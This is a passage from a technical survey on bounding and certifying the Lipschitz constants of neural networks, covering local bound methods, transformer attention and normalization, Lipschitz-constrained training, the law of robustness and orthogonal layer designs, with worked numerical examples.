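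An older method, RecurJac, stores only a lower and an upper limit for each Jacobian entry, which loses information at every uncertain ReLU. For example, if an entry J lies between −1 and 2 and the ReLU's slope s lies between 0 and 1, the limits imply only that sJ lies between −1 and 2. The linear bound sJ ≤ 2(J + 1)/3 is more informative because it equals 2 when J = 2 but 0 when J = −1. Since this bound still depends on J, later steps can account for some cancellations.

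The limits from the forward pass widen with depth. If a neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, and each incoming value can vary by w, its input may appear to vary by 10w. After six such layers with their ReLUs on, an uncertainty of one millionth grows to 1. More ReLUs then appear able to switch on or off, which loosens the bound on the Jacobian. Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative when the region is large.

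### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* adds local slope limits to the layer-by-layer semidefinite method of ECLipsE, using a Euclidean ball around a chosen input as its region. At each layer, the algorithm bounds the range of each neuron's input over the ball and uses that range to narrow the neuron's slope limits. For example, a tanh neuron whose input stays between 2 and 3 has slopes between about 0.01 and 0.07, instead of between 0 and 1. The algorithm then solves a small semidefinite program with these limits and passes a matrix summarizing the result to the next layer.

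The original ECLipsE assumed that every neuron's lower slope limit is zero, so using separate limits for each neuron required generalizing its semidefinite programs. The computation still grows only linearly with depth, and one variant replaces the semidefinite programs with formulas.

As the ball shrinks, the slope limits of smooth activation functions converge to the slopes at the ball's centre. A ReLU's slope becomes fixed once the ball is small enough, unless its input is exactly zero at the centre. When every slope is fixed, the network's Jacobian is a single matrix, and the bound is that matrix's norm. In experiments, the bounds for very small balls approached the Jacobian norm that automatic differentiation gives at the centre. Unlike that norm, the bounds are proven to hold throughout the ball.

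### A method for regressors that covers rounding errors

LipMIP is exact in theory, but its solver uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, developed a method for feedforward regression networks that accounts for these errors. It uses interval arithmetic and always rounds outward, so with three decimals, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. The interval computed for the gradient over a region therefore contains every true gradient there.

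The method uses the generalized gradient, so it can treat smooth and ReLU networks alike. Zhou and colleagues prove that it can approximate the local constant as closely as the user wants, both for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks whose switching boundaries meet generically. The arithmetic can use as many digits as necessary. They state that the method does not scale and see its main use as providing reliable values for testing faster methods.

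### From a local bound to a certified radius

If L(r) is a Lipschitz bound that holds within a distance r of the input x, the certified radius is

min(r, ε/L(r)).

A larger region raises the first number but usually lowers the second, because L(r) tends to grow with r. The best choice is therefore near the point where r = ε/L(r), and the certifier can find it by trying different values of r. Suppose the camera network has a tolerance of 0.5 m and the following local bounds around one image:

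| Region radius r | Bound L(r), m per unit | ε/L(r) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.006 | 80 | 0.00625 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

Each row is a valid certificate, so the certifier can use the largest radius, 0.006, which is about one and a half grey levels in one colour channel. A global bound of 1,000 would give a radius of only 0.0005.

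Combining the rows gives a slightly larger radius. The output can change by at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 m within distance 0.001 of x, and by at most another 80 × 0.005 = 0.4 m from there to distance 0.006. This leaves 0.05 m of the tolerance, which at 100 m per unit allows another 0.0005, for a total radius of 0.0065.

A local constant covers every pair of inputs in the region, but the certificate only needs to compare x with the other inputs. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) uses this difference. If a ReLU's input is −1 at x and can rise to at most 0.5 in the region, its output rises by at most 0.5 while its input rises by 1.5. The output therefore changes by at most 1/3 as much as the input, although the ReLU's slope reaches 1 within the region.

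For a single input, the certifier can also skip the Lipschitz constant and bound the output directly. Jordan and Dimakis note that earlier mixed-integer methods do this by modelling only the forward pass, while LipMIP also models the backward pass. If the direct check runs to completion, the radius it certifies is at least as large as the one from the exact local constant.

A certifier that uses local bounds instead of a global one has to compute a new bound for every input, so certificates for a set of test images do not apply to new images. If a camera takes 30 images a second, the certifier has 33 milliseconds to compute each bound. On the 60-neuron digit network, FastLip would meet that limit, but LipMIP would take about 2,000 times as long as the limit allows.

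If the inputs have known limits, as a controller's sensor readings often do, a single Lipschitz bound can cover the whole operating range. However, more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive over a large region, which can loosen the bound. Dividing the region into smaller boxes tightens the bounds, but splitting the range of each of 12 sensors into ten intervals already produces 10¹² boxes.

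## Attention, normalization and bounds for transformers

The methods above assume fixed weight matrices with simple activation functions between them. Transformers, which underlie current language models and many image models, also contain attention layers, which compute some of their weights from the input. Standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, though it has a finite one if the inputs are limited in size. Researchers' bounds for a transformer with 145 million weights are either extremely large or come with a large loss of accuracy.

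### Why the slope of attention has no limit

A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as words or square patches of an image, and represents each piece by a vector called a token. Self-attention replaces every token with a weighted average of all the tokens. For tokens x₁ to xₙ, it first computes a score xᵢᵀAxⱼ for each pair, where A comes from trained weights. Softmax turns the scores of token i into weights Pᵢ₁ to Pᵢₙ, and the output for token i is

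V(Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ),

where V is another trained matrix. Most transformers run several such operations, called heads, side by side and combine their outputs.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no finite global constant unless the trained matrices are zero. Their argument is simplest when each token is a single number and A and V are 1. If token i is 0, all its scores are 0, so its weights are all 1/n. The slope of its output with respect to its own value is then the variance of the tokens plus 1/n. The variance can be arbitrarily large, so the slope is unbounded.

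For the tokens 0, R and −R, the slope for the first token is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. In the last case, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57, because most of the weight shifts onto the token at 100. Kim and colleagues show that the result also holds in the max and ℓ1 norms and that adding biases to the scores does not help.

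### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Pixel values have a fixed range, and a language model takes its input vectors from a finite table, so the tokens in practice cannot be arbitrarily large. If no token is longer than R, the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

as Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved. The bound grows with R², like the slope in the example, and with the square root of the number of tokens.

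The factor √n can arise when every token puts all its weight on the same token, because moving that one token by δ then moves all n outputs by δ, a total Euclidean change of √n δ. Castin and colleagues prove that the worst case does grow this fast for realistic sequence lengths. On ordinary text, the slopes they measured in the language model BERT grew more slowly, roughly with the fourth root of n. In a trained GPT-2, the growth could be faster than √n, apparently because longer texts also produced larger token vectors.

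The same paper also gives a bound that does not depend on the number of tokens n, but this bound grows exponentially with ‖A‖R². The paper's measurements on BERT and GPT-2 imply that ‖A‖R² is at least on the order of 100. With ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and n = 1,000, the bound that depends on n is about 11,000 and the one that does not is about 10⁸⁹, so the latter is useful only for extremely long sequences.

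Multiplying the √n factors of several layers overstates how much the layers together can stretch a change. For an image of 196 patches, √n = 14, and the factors of twelve attention layers multiply to about 6 × 10¹³. But if the attention weights were fixed and V left every token unchanged, each layer would only average the tokens. Repeated averaging still produces averages of the original tokens, so all twelve layers together could stretch a change by at most 14. The factor disappears if a change is measured by the largest change in any single token, since averaging cannot increase that.

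The bound is also smaller if only the token that computes the scores changes and the tokens it averages stay fixed. *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) then gives a bound of ‖A‖ ‖V‖ R², regardless of the number of tokens. For the numbers 0, 100 and −100, the bound is 10,000 and the slope at zero is 6,667. But a change to a photograph usually alters many patches, so an image certificate must also cover changes to the tokens being averaged.

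### Bounds that use the attention weights

The bounds above depend only on the sizes of the tokens and matrices. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, also use the attention weights at a given input. If X is the matrix of all tokens and P the matrix of attention weights, they bound the norm of the Jacobian of one head by

‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ m),

where m is the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian for any token. If a token's two largest attention weights are p₁ and p₂, that norm is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This is 0.5 for two equal weights, but only 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.005 for 196 equal weights. Attention is therefore least sensitive when a token puts nearly all its weight on one token or spreads it evenly over many.

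On ViT-L, a large image transformer, this limit on the softmax norm was on average 3.5% above the exact value, while an earlier limit was 85% above it. The resulting bound on the attention Jacobian was also clearly tighter than earlier ones, but it holds only at a single input. Yudin and colleagues note that continuity extends the bound to a neighbourhood, but the certifier still has to work out how much the bound can grow there. For example, if no score can change by more than 0.1 in the region, no attention weight can grow by more than a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. The certifier can therefore limit m over the region, but it must first prove a limit on how much the scores can change in every layer.

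### Attention with a finite constant

Another option is to change the attention formula rather than limit the inputs. Kim and colleagues apply the same transformation to both tokens and use the negative squared distance between the results as the score. A distant token then gets an exponentially small weight, which more than offsets the growth of R². If the scores in the three-token example are −(xᵢ − xⱼ)², the slope for the first token stays below 1.7 for every R. Kim and colleagues prove that this L2 attention has a finite global constant, with a bound that grows roughly like √n log n in the Euclidean norm and log n in the max norm.

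In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) subtract a small multiple η of the attention output from the token and use the same matrix for A and V. The attention output is then the gradient of a convex function of the token, and a small enough gradient descent step on such a function never moves two points further apart. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the token if the other tokens are fixed and η is at most 2 divided by the largest ‖Ay‖² over all tokens y.

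Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers made of these layers, with a single number as output, can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the chosen token and has a finite Lipschitz constant in the others. These functions include regression functions, but the theorem does not address how well such transformers can be trained. The constant for changes to the other tokens is finite but depends on the input region and the depth, so a certificate for a whole image would not have the constant 1.

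Another option is to avoid attention, as LipNeXt does for images and *LipSSM* (2026) does for sequences.

### Layer normalization

Most transformers also normalize their tokens. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides the result by √(variance + c), where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies each entry by a trained factor and adds a trained number.

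Normalization keeps the inputs to attention bounded. If the normalization layer's learned scale factors are all 1 and its biases are 0, a token with 768 entries leaves the layer with a length of at most √768, or about 27.7. The bound by Castin and colleagues therefore applies with R = √768, however large the original token was.

But normalization can itself be very steep. If a token's entries are almost equal, their variance is close to zero, and the layer divides small differences by about √c, where c is a small constant added to the variance. For the common value c = 10⁻⁵, the slope there is 1/√c, or about 316. In a transformer with 24 blocks and two normalization layers per block, the Lipschitz constants of the 48 normalization layers alone multiply to 10¹²⁰. Brau and colleagues point out that without c, the slope is unbounded.

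Real activations stay far from this worst case. At a variance of 1, the slope is about 1. A certifier can use this smaller slope only after proving that the variance stays high throughout the input region, and a loose lower bound on the variance is not enough. If the variance is known only to stay above 0.01, each layer can still have a slope of nearly 10, and the bound for 48 layers is almost 10⁴⁸.

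A gentler way to limit token size than normalization is to shorten tokens longer than R to length R and leave the rest unchanged. This operation has Lipschitz constant 1 in the Euclidean norm because it moves each token to the nearest point of the ball of radius R. Normalization has a large slope because it also stretches short tokens.

LipsFormer, a transformer designed to be Lipschitz continuous, normalizes by subtracting the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. In attention, it replaces the dot product with cosine similarity, which divides by the vectors' lengths and so needs a stabilizing constant. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the official code sets this constant to zero, which may rule out a finite bound.

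### Training under a Lipschitz limit

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers whose weights stayed under a norm limit throughout training. They removed layer normalization and made three other changes to the architecture:

- With N residual connections, each one computes (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)g(x) instead of x + g(x), so it is 1-Lipschitz whenever its branch g is.
- Attention divides its scores by the dimension d of the vectors it compares instead of the usual √d, and multiplies its output by 1/3. This makes it 1-Lipschitz if its inputs have norm at most 1.
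- The activation function is GELU divided by 1.1289, its steepest slope.

They measure a token by its root mean square (RMS), its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries. They measure a change to the whole input by the largest RMS change in any token. In this norm, averaging n tokens adds no factor of √n.

Some training methods adjust each weight matrix after every step to keep its norm below a cap σ. Spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix, while the spectral soft cap applies a polynomial that mainly reduces the largest singular values. The soft cap relies on the optimizer Muon, whose steps have a known maximum norm, so the polynomial can be just strong enough to undo the largest increase in norm a step can cause. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon reached lower errors at lower Lipschitz bounds than the more common optimizer AdamW.

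The small networks included image classifiers with a single hidden layer and no attention. Two of them classified about 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other, trained with AdamW and ordinary weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. The first also kept more of its accuracy under attack. However, it was less confident in the correct class on unaltered images, which suggests smaller margins, so its certified radii may be less than 500 times as large, even though its bound is about 500 times smaller.

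A transformer with 2 million weights, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, was right 60% of the time with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its validation loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.29, against 1.47 for a larger published baseline without a Lipschitz limit. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Their lowest loss was 1.20, with a bound of about 6.

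The results were much worse for a transformer with 145 million weights that predicts the next token of internet text. The table gives the largest entry in any activation vector over a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with normalization | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| σ = 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
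| σ = 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| σ = 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| LipsFormer, with a nonzero constant | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| σ = 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Keeping the Lipschitz bound at 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The weight limits helped training, since the same architecture diverged with neither the limits nor normalization.

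### Where 10²⁶⁴ comes from

Like the product bound, this one needs only the norms of the weight matrices. The calculation first bounds the size of the activations at every layer and then multiplies the Lipschitz bounds of the residual blocks. The Lipschitz bound for attention grows with the square of the activation size, so a large activation bound from the first step makes the product in the second step much larger.

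With σ = 16 and 24 residual connections, one attention branch and the dense layers after it can multiply the activation limit by about 47. After eleven such pairs, the limit is around 10¹⁸, and the twelfth attention layer's bound contains the square of this limit, about 10³⁷. The bounds for earlier attention layers contain smaller powers of 47. The exponent of the final bound therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth, whereas for a plain chain of layers it grows in proportion to depth.

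The largest activation observed in this model was 160, far below 10¹⁸. The bound is therefore probably extremely loose, as Newhouse and colleagues also suspect, but small activations do not guarantee a small slope. A proven limit on activation size, such as the one imposed by the shortening operation above, would stop the squared term from growing with depth, but the model might then predict less accurately.

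The published figures also need small corrections before they can serve as certificates. The formula for the dense layers divides by 1.1289 even though the rescaled GELU already accounts for that factor. Over twelve such blocks, this understates the bound by a factor of at most about 4.3. Spectral normalization let weight norms exceed the cap by around 10%, so a bound calculated from the cap would be too low. Neither correction matters much for a bound of 10²⁶⁴, but together they could noticeably raise the bound of 10.

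### What these bounds would certify

These experiments involve language and image classification. A regression transformer can use the same layers followed by a final layer that returns numbers, so the same calculation would bound its Lipschitz constant, but the accuracy figures do not apply to regression.

If the camera network had a bound of 10²⁶⁴ m per unit and a tolerance of 0.5 m, its certified radius would be 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁵, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. To cover a change of one grey level in one colour channel, the tolerance would have to be about 4 × 10²⁶¹ m, while the observable universe is about 10²⁷ m across. Another norm would change these figures by a factor of a few thousand at most.

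A bound of 10 m per unit in the norm used by Newhouse and colleagues would be very useful for a transformer that reads image patches directly as tokens and returns one coordinate in metres. With a tolerance of 0.5 m, the radius is 0.05, as it was for a Euclidean bound of 10, but it covers changing every channel of every pixel by 12 grey levels at once, while the Euclidean radius covers a change of that size in only one channel of one pixel.

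*BlockCert* (2025) certifies local Lipschitz bounds for selected dense sublayers of TinyLlama-1.1B, a standard transformer language model with a billion weights. Its guarantee for the whole model depends on a Lipschitz property that the paper assumes without proving. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and considered Lipschitz-limited transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

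## How small the constant can be while the network still fits its data

Even an exact Lipschitz constant would leave some networks without a useful certificate, because a network that fits very different labels at nearby inputs must have a large constant. If two training inputs lie 0.1 apart and their labels differ by 5, any function that fits both labels exactly has a Lipschitz constant L of at least 5/0.1 = 50. With an output tolerance ε of 0.5, the certified radius ε/L is then at most 0.01.

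No other kind of certificate can guarantee a radius larger than 0.01 at every input. The output changes by 5 between the two inputs, so if the line between them is divided into ten pieces of length 0.01, the output changes by at least 0.5 along at least one piece. From the end of that piece, an input change of 0.01 is enough to use up the tolerance of 0.5.

If the network may miss each label by up to η, the minimum constant falls to (5 − 2η)/0.1. Allowing errors of 0.5 reduces the minimum from 50 to 40, which raises the largest possible radius to 0.0125. If errors of 2.5 are allowed, the network can return the average of the two labels everywhere, so its constant can be 0.

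### The steepest pair in a dataset

For a whole dataset, the constant must be at least the steepest slope between any two data points. Some function always attains this minimum. If L is the steepest slope, xᵢ are the inputs and yᵢ the labels, one such function is

f(x) = min over i of (yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖).

The function f(x) = minⱼ (yⱼ + L‖x − xⱼ‖), called the McShane–Whitney extension, fits the data with Lipschitz constant L if no two labels differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. Each term has constant L, so their minimum does too. At the input xᵢ, term i equals yᵢ, and the condition on the labels ensures that no other term is smaller. For several outputs, Kirszbraun's theorem guarantees that a function with constant L still fits the data when distances are measured in Euclidean norms.

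The highest function with constant L that fits the data is the minimum over i of yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖, and the lowest is the maximum over i of yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖. All other such functions lie between these two. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) points out that the gap between them therefore measures how strongly the data determine the prediction at a new input. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) uses the midpoint of the gap as a prediction rule for noisy data.

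With images, the steepest pair can rule out a certificate before anyone trains a network. Suppose a Euclidean certificate for the camera network must guarantee that changing every channel value by one grey level moves the predicted position by at most 0.5 m. Positions at opposite ends of a 100 m scene are 200 times that distance apart, so their images would have to differ by at least 200 times the one-level change. That is a root-mean-square difference of 200 grey levels out of 255, almost the difference between black and white, which two photographs of the same scene will hardly ever reach.

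In the max norm, the two images need to differ by 200 levels in only one channel value. The Euclidean certificate requires a larger difference because it also covers changes of the same Euclidean length concentrated in a few channel values, such as switching 18 of them from 0 to 1.

### Jumps and steep regions

If the correct output jumps, no network with a finite Lipschitz constant can fit it exactly. For example, if the target is 0 for negative inputs and 10 for positive ones, a network with constant L needs a ramp at least 10/L wide to get from 0 to 10, and its predictions on the ramp are wrong. With L = 100, the ramp is 0.1 wide, and a tolerance of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.005. Raising L to 1,000 narrows the ramp to 0.01 but cuts the radius to 0.0005.

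The global constant depends on the steepest place, so the global certificate gives this small radius everywhere, even at an input 1 away from the jump, where a change of 0.9 would have no effect. A local constant gives a larger radius at inputs far from the jump.

Sometimes the choice of output creates the jump. An object that turns from 359° to 1° has rotated only 2°, but its angle value falls by 358°. A network can avoid this jump by returning the angle's cosine and sine. Changing coordinates doesn't help when two distant corridors look alike, because nearly identical images then correspond to positions that are far apart.

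### Why classifiers have more freedom

Dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same decision for every input. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues use this argument in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) to reject the common belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are poor classifiers. They trained one to reproduce 99.96% of randomly assigned labels on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. For regression, they accept that the constraint causes an "obvious lack of expressiveness". Rescaling doesn't work there, because dividing the outputs by 50 would turn a correct prediction of 5 into 0.1.

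Dividing a classifier's scores does not make it more robust, however, because its margins shrink by the same factor as its Lipschitz constant. A regression network's outputs can also be rescaled, for example from metres to kilometres, which shrinks the constant and the tolerance together. But rescaling cannot change the ratio of the label differences to the tolerance, and this ratio limits the certified radius.

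A classifier's advantage is that only its decision boundary matters, so training can choose any convenient function on either side. With two classes, the network can return the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This signed distance has Lipschitz constant 1 however jagged the boundary is, and its absolute value is the distance to the nearest point where the decision changes. Leino proves that for every decision boundary of a Lipschitz classifier, there is a function with that boundary for which a global Lipschitz certificate identifies exactly the robust inputs.

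In principle, a classifier loses nothing by using a global Lipschitz constant. But in regression, the target determines where the function is steep and where it is flat, so a global constant gives a certified radius that is too small where the function is flat.

Classifiers still face limits from their data and their architecture. If two images of different classes lie a distance r apart, they cannot both have a certified radius above r/2. Leino also shows that ReLU and MinMax networks cannot represent the ideal function exactly, because that function curves around corners of the decision boundary, while the networks' functions consist of flat pieces. For a right-angled corner in ten dimensions, a simple network fails to certify more than 99% of the points in a small cube beside the corner, although those points are robust. Adding neurons reduces the share of robust points that the network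 fails to certify.

Small constants can hurt classifiers in practice because the usual training loss depends on the scale of the scores. Cross-entropy rewards large score differences, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot produce between nearby inputs. Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the default value of the loss's temperature, a factor that multiplies the scores. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) found in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* that too small a constant made decision boundaries too smooth. They adjusted the loss to the network's current constant, which let the constant grow as long as the margins grew with it. This allowed them to certify more images.

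Some regression tasks need only a small constant. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network with an ordinary squared-error loss to return the signed distance from a snowflake-shaped curve, and it succeeded because that target has slope 1. An autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, also has a target of slope 1. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders constrained to constant 1 in a learned norm, and the autoencoders' reconstruction errors were still 12 to 24% lower than those of principal component analysis, the standard linear method.

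### The law of robustness

The steepest pair of data points gives the smallest constant of any function that fits the data, but a network with few parameters may be unable to represent that function. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy data points in d dimensions closely enough, its constant is at least of order

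√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. They call this a law of robustness. It rests on three assumptions:

- The labels, which lie between −1 and 1, contain noise. Even the best possible prediction from the input leaves a mean squared error of σ² > 0, and the model's error on the training data is below σ² by a fixed amount.
- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
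- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that for a random input, a function with constant L differs from its average by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some fixed c. Gaussian inputs and uniform points on a sphere, scaled to a length of about 1, have this property. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify.

The proof idea is easiest to see with random labels of 1 and −1. Suppose a function with constant L is fixed before the data are drawn. Isoperimetry keeps its output near its average for almost all inputs, so it cannot often be near 1 and also often near −1. It comes near the less likely of these two values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Around half the data points have that label, so the function fits all n points with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p bounded parameters can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different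 functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

With 100,000 data points in 1,000 dimensions, nd is 100 million. The formula then gives a constant of 10 for a million parameters and 1 for 100 million parameters. At a tolerance of 0.05, the corresponding radii are 0.005 and 0.05. Halving the constant takes four times as many parameters. These figures show how the limit scales but are not proven values, because the version of the proof with explicit constants gives a limit at least 100 times lower for Gaussian inputs.

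Random points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions are almost certainly more than 1 apart, so the slope between any two data points in this example is no more than 2. Bubeck and Sellke construct a function with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each data point. The function has to store every input and label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, so the law's estimate of about nd parameters is close to the best possible.

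The law applies only when the labels are noisy and the network fits them more closely than the noise level. Without noise, the target could be a linear function with a small slope, which a model can fit with d + 1 parameters however many data points there are. If position labels have random errors of 0.3 m, the law does not apply to a network whose root-mean-square training error is 0.3 m or more. Bubeck and Sellke mention stopping training early as a way to avoid the limit.

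Fitting the label noise does not reduce the error on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the error on training and new data when an attacker may move each input by a distance ρ. If the training error is 0.1 and the Lipschitz constant L times ρ is 0.05, the attacked training error is at most 0.15. With label noise of 0.3, the error on new data is still at least 0.3, so a small constant does not prevent overfitting.

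### Later versions and objections

The pixel count probably overstates d for real images, because they vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke therefore assumed a dimension about a hundred times below the pixel count for ImageNet. They speculated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained models of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant for any inputs in a bounded region. This leaves open whether about n parameters can be enough to keep the constant small, and they point to robust ImageNet models with only 10 to 100 million parameters. However, their bound is weaker because it must hold for every distribution on that region, so it does not show that n parameters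 suffice when the inputs satisfy isoperimetry.

Wu and colleagues also proved that the constant is at least of order n^(1/d) for any model whose training error is below the noise level, whatever its size. A million points in a three-dimensional unit ball have neighbours about 0.01 apart, and the noise in their labels does not shrink with that distance, so the constant is at least of order 100. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.01. The bound therefore matters for regression with few input dimensions, such as a few sensor readings, where fitting more noisy data makes the network steeper.

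In general, the law of robustness requires some restriction on the weights. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that violates it, using a specially designed activation function and a single, enormous parameter. For two-layer networks, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* that fitting n data points with m neurons requires a constant of at least order √(n/m), whatever the weights. A constant of order 1 would then require about one neuron per data point. Shmalo (2026) proved the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. The proof uses the fact that a function with constant L cannot change its slope by more than 2L at a kink, so a small constant limits the effective weight of every neuron. A weaker bound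 holds for networks with several outputs.

The need for parameters also applies to classification. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024) extends the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. Rescaling makes the Lipschitz constant uninformative for a classifier, so von Berg, Fono and colleagues, in *The Price of Robustness* (2026), instead use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under similar assumptions, they find that a classifier also needs about nd parameters to fit noisy labels while keeping this distance large.

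Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study how many parameters a ReLU classifier needs to correctly label every training point and all inputs within a given radius of it. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, this takes almost no more parameters than labeling the points alone, as long as the radius is below one millionth of the distance between the closest points with different labels. Larger radii require more parameters.

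### Large enough to be smooth, small enough to certify

Where the law applies, a small constant can require many parameters, but the tighter bounding methods only work on small networks. The example above needs about 100 million parameters for a constant of order 1, roughly twice as many as the largest network in the ECLipsE-Fast tests has.

Bubeck and Sellke show that compressing a large network into a smaller one that LipSDP can handle relaxes the limit by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the original network, so compression does not avoid the problem.

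A large network can still have a large constant, because the law gives only a lower limit. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, prove this for random features, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. They measure sensitivity as the length of the input times the length of the gradient. When the network has enough inputs relative to the number of data points, n, its sensitivity at a typical test input grows at least as fast as n^(1/6), however many neurons it has. For another simplified model, the neural tangent kernel with a symmetric activation function, the sensitivity does fall to the order that the law allows.

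For a small controller, keeping the constant small conflicts much less with fitting the data. The controller with 12 sensor readings has about 5,000 parameters and is small enough for LipSDP. For 10,000 noisy examples fitted below the noise level, √(nd/p) is only about 5.

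## Networks built to keep a chosen Lipschitz constant

A designer can choose the Lipschitz constant L first and train only networks that respect it, whereas the methods so far try to bound the constant of a finished network. The simplest way to keep the constant at or below L is to build a network g that is 1-Lipschitz whatever values training gives its parameters, and then multiply its output by L. The regression network f(x) = L·g(x) has a constant of at most L because the multiplication scales every difference between outputs by L.

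Suppose the camera network has a tolerance of 0.5 m and the designer wants a certified radius of 0.05, which requires L = 10. The designer divides the position labels by 10, trains g on the scaled labels, and multiplies its predictions by 10. The radius is then 0.05 for every image, with no further computation. The difficulty is now in training g to fit the labels.

### Why the layers should preserve length

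A network is 1-Lipschitz if each of its layers is, and dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes the linear layers 1-Lipschitz. But the resulting network may be much flatter than this bound allows. If each of 20 layers halves a certain change in the input, only about a millionth of that change reaches the output. The bound of 1 is still valid but loose, and in a network built this way, looseness reduces accuracy because the network cannot reach the slope the designer allowed.

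Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which gives ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², so W preserves every length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so for a chain of them the product bound and the true constant are both 1. Kuang and colleagues prove a partial converse, that if several square matrices multiply to the identity and the product of their norms is 1, then each matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal one.

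### Keeping the matrices within the limit

An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to W, and the sum is generally no longer orthogonal. One remedy is to add the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss. This pushes W towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it, so the certifier still has to compute the norm of W.

Björck orthonormalization repeatedly replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which changes each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Singular values that start between 0 and 1 never rise above 1, so, apart from rounding errors, the norm limit holds even if the designer stops early.

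Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix W by its spectral norm, which brings the largest singular value to 1 but may leave the others far below it. To guarantee the Lipschitz constant, it needs an upper bound on the norm, which the power method does not give.

Other methods compute W from a matrix θ that training can change freely. The matrix A = θ − θᵀ satisfies Aᵀ = −A, and for every such A both of these matrices are orthogonal:

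- the Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹
- the exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

When A is skew-symmetric, exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. If A is 2 by 2 with off-diagonal entries 1 and −1, the Cayley transform gives a rotation by 90° and the exponential gives a rotation by one radian, about 57°.

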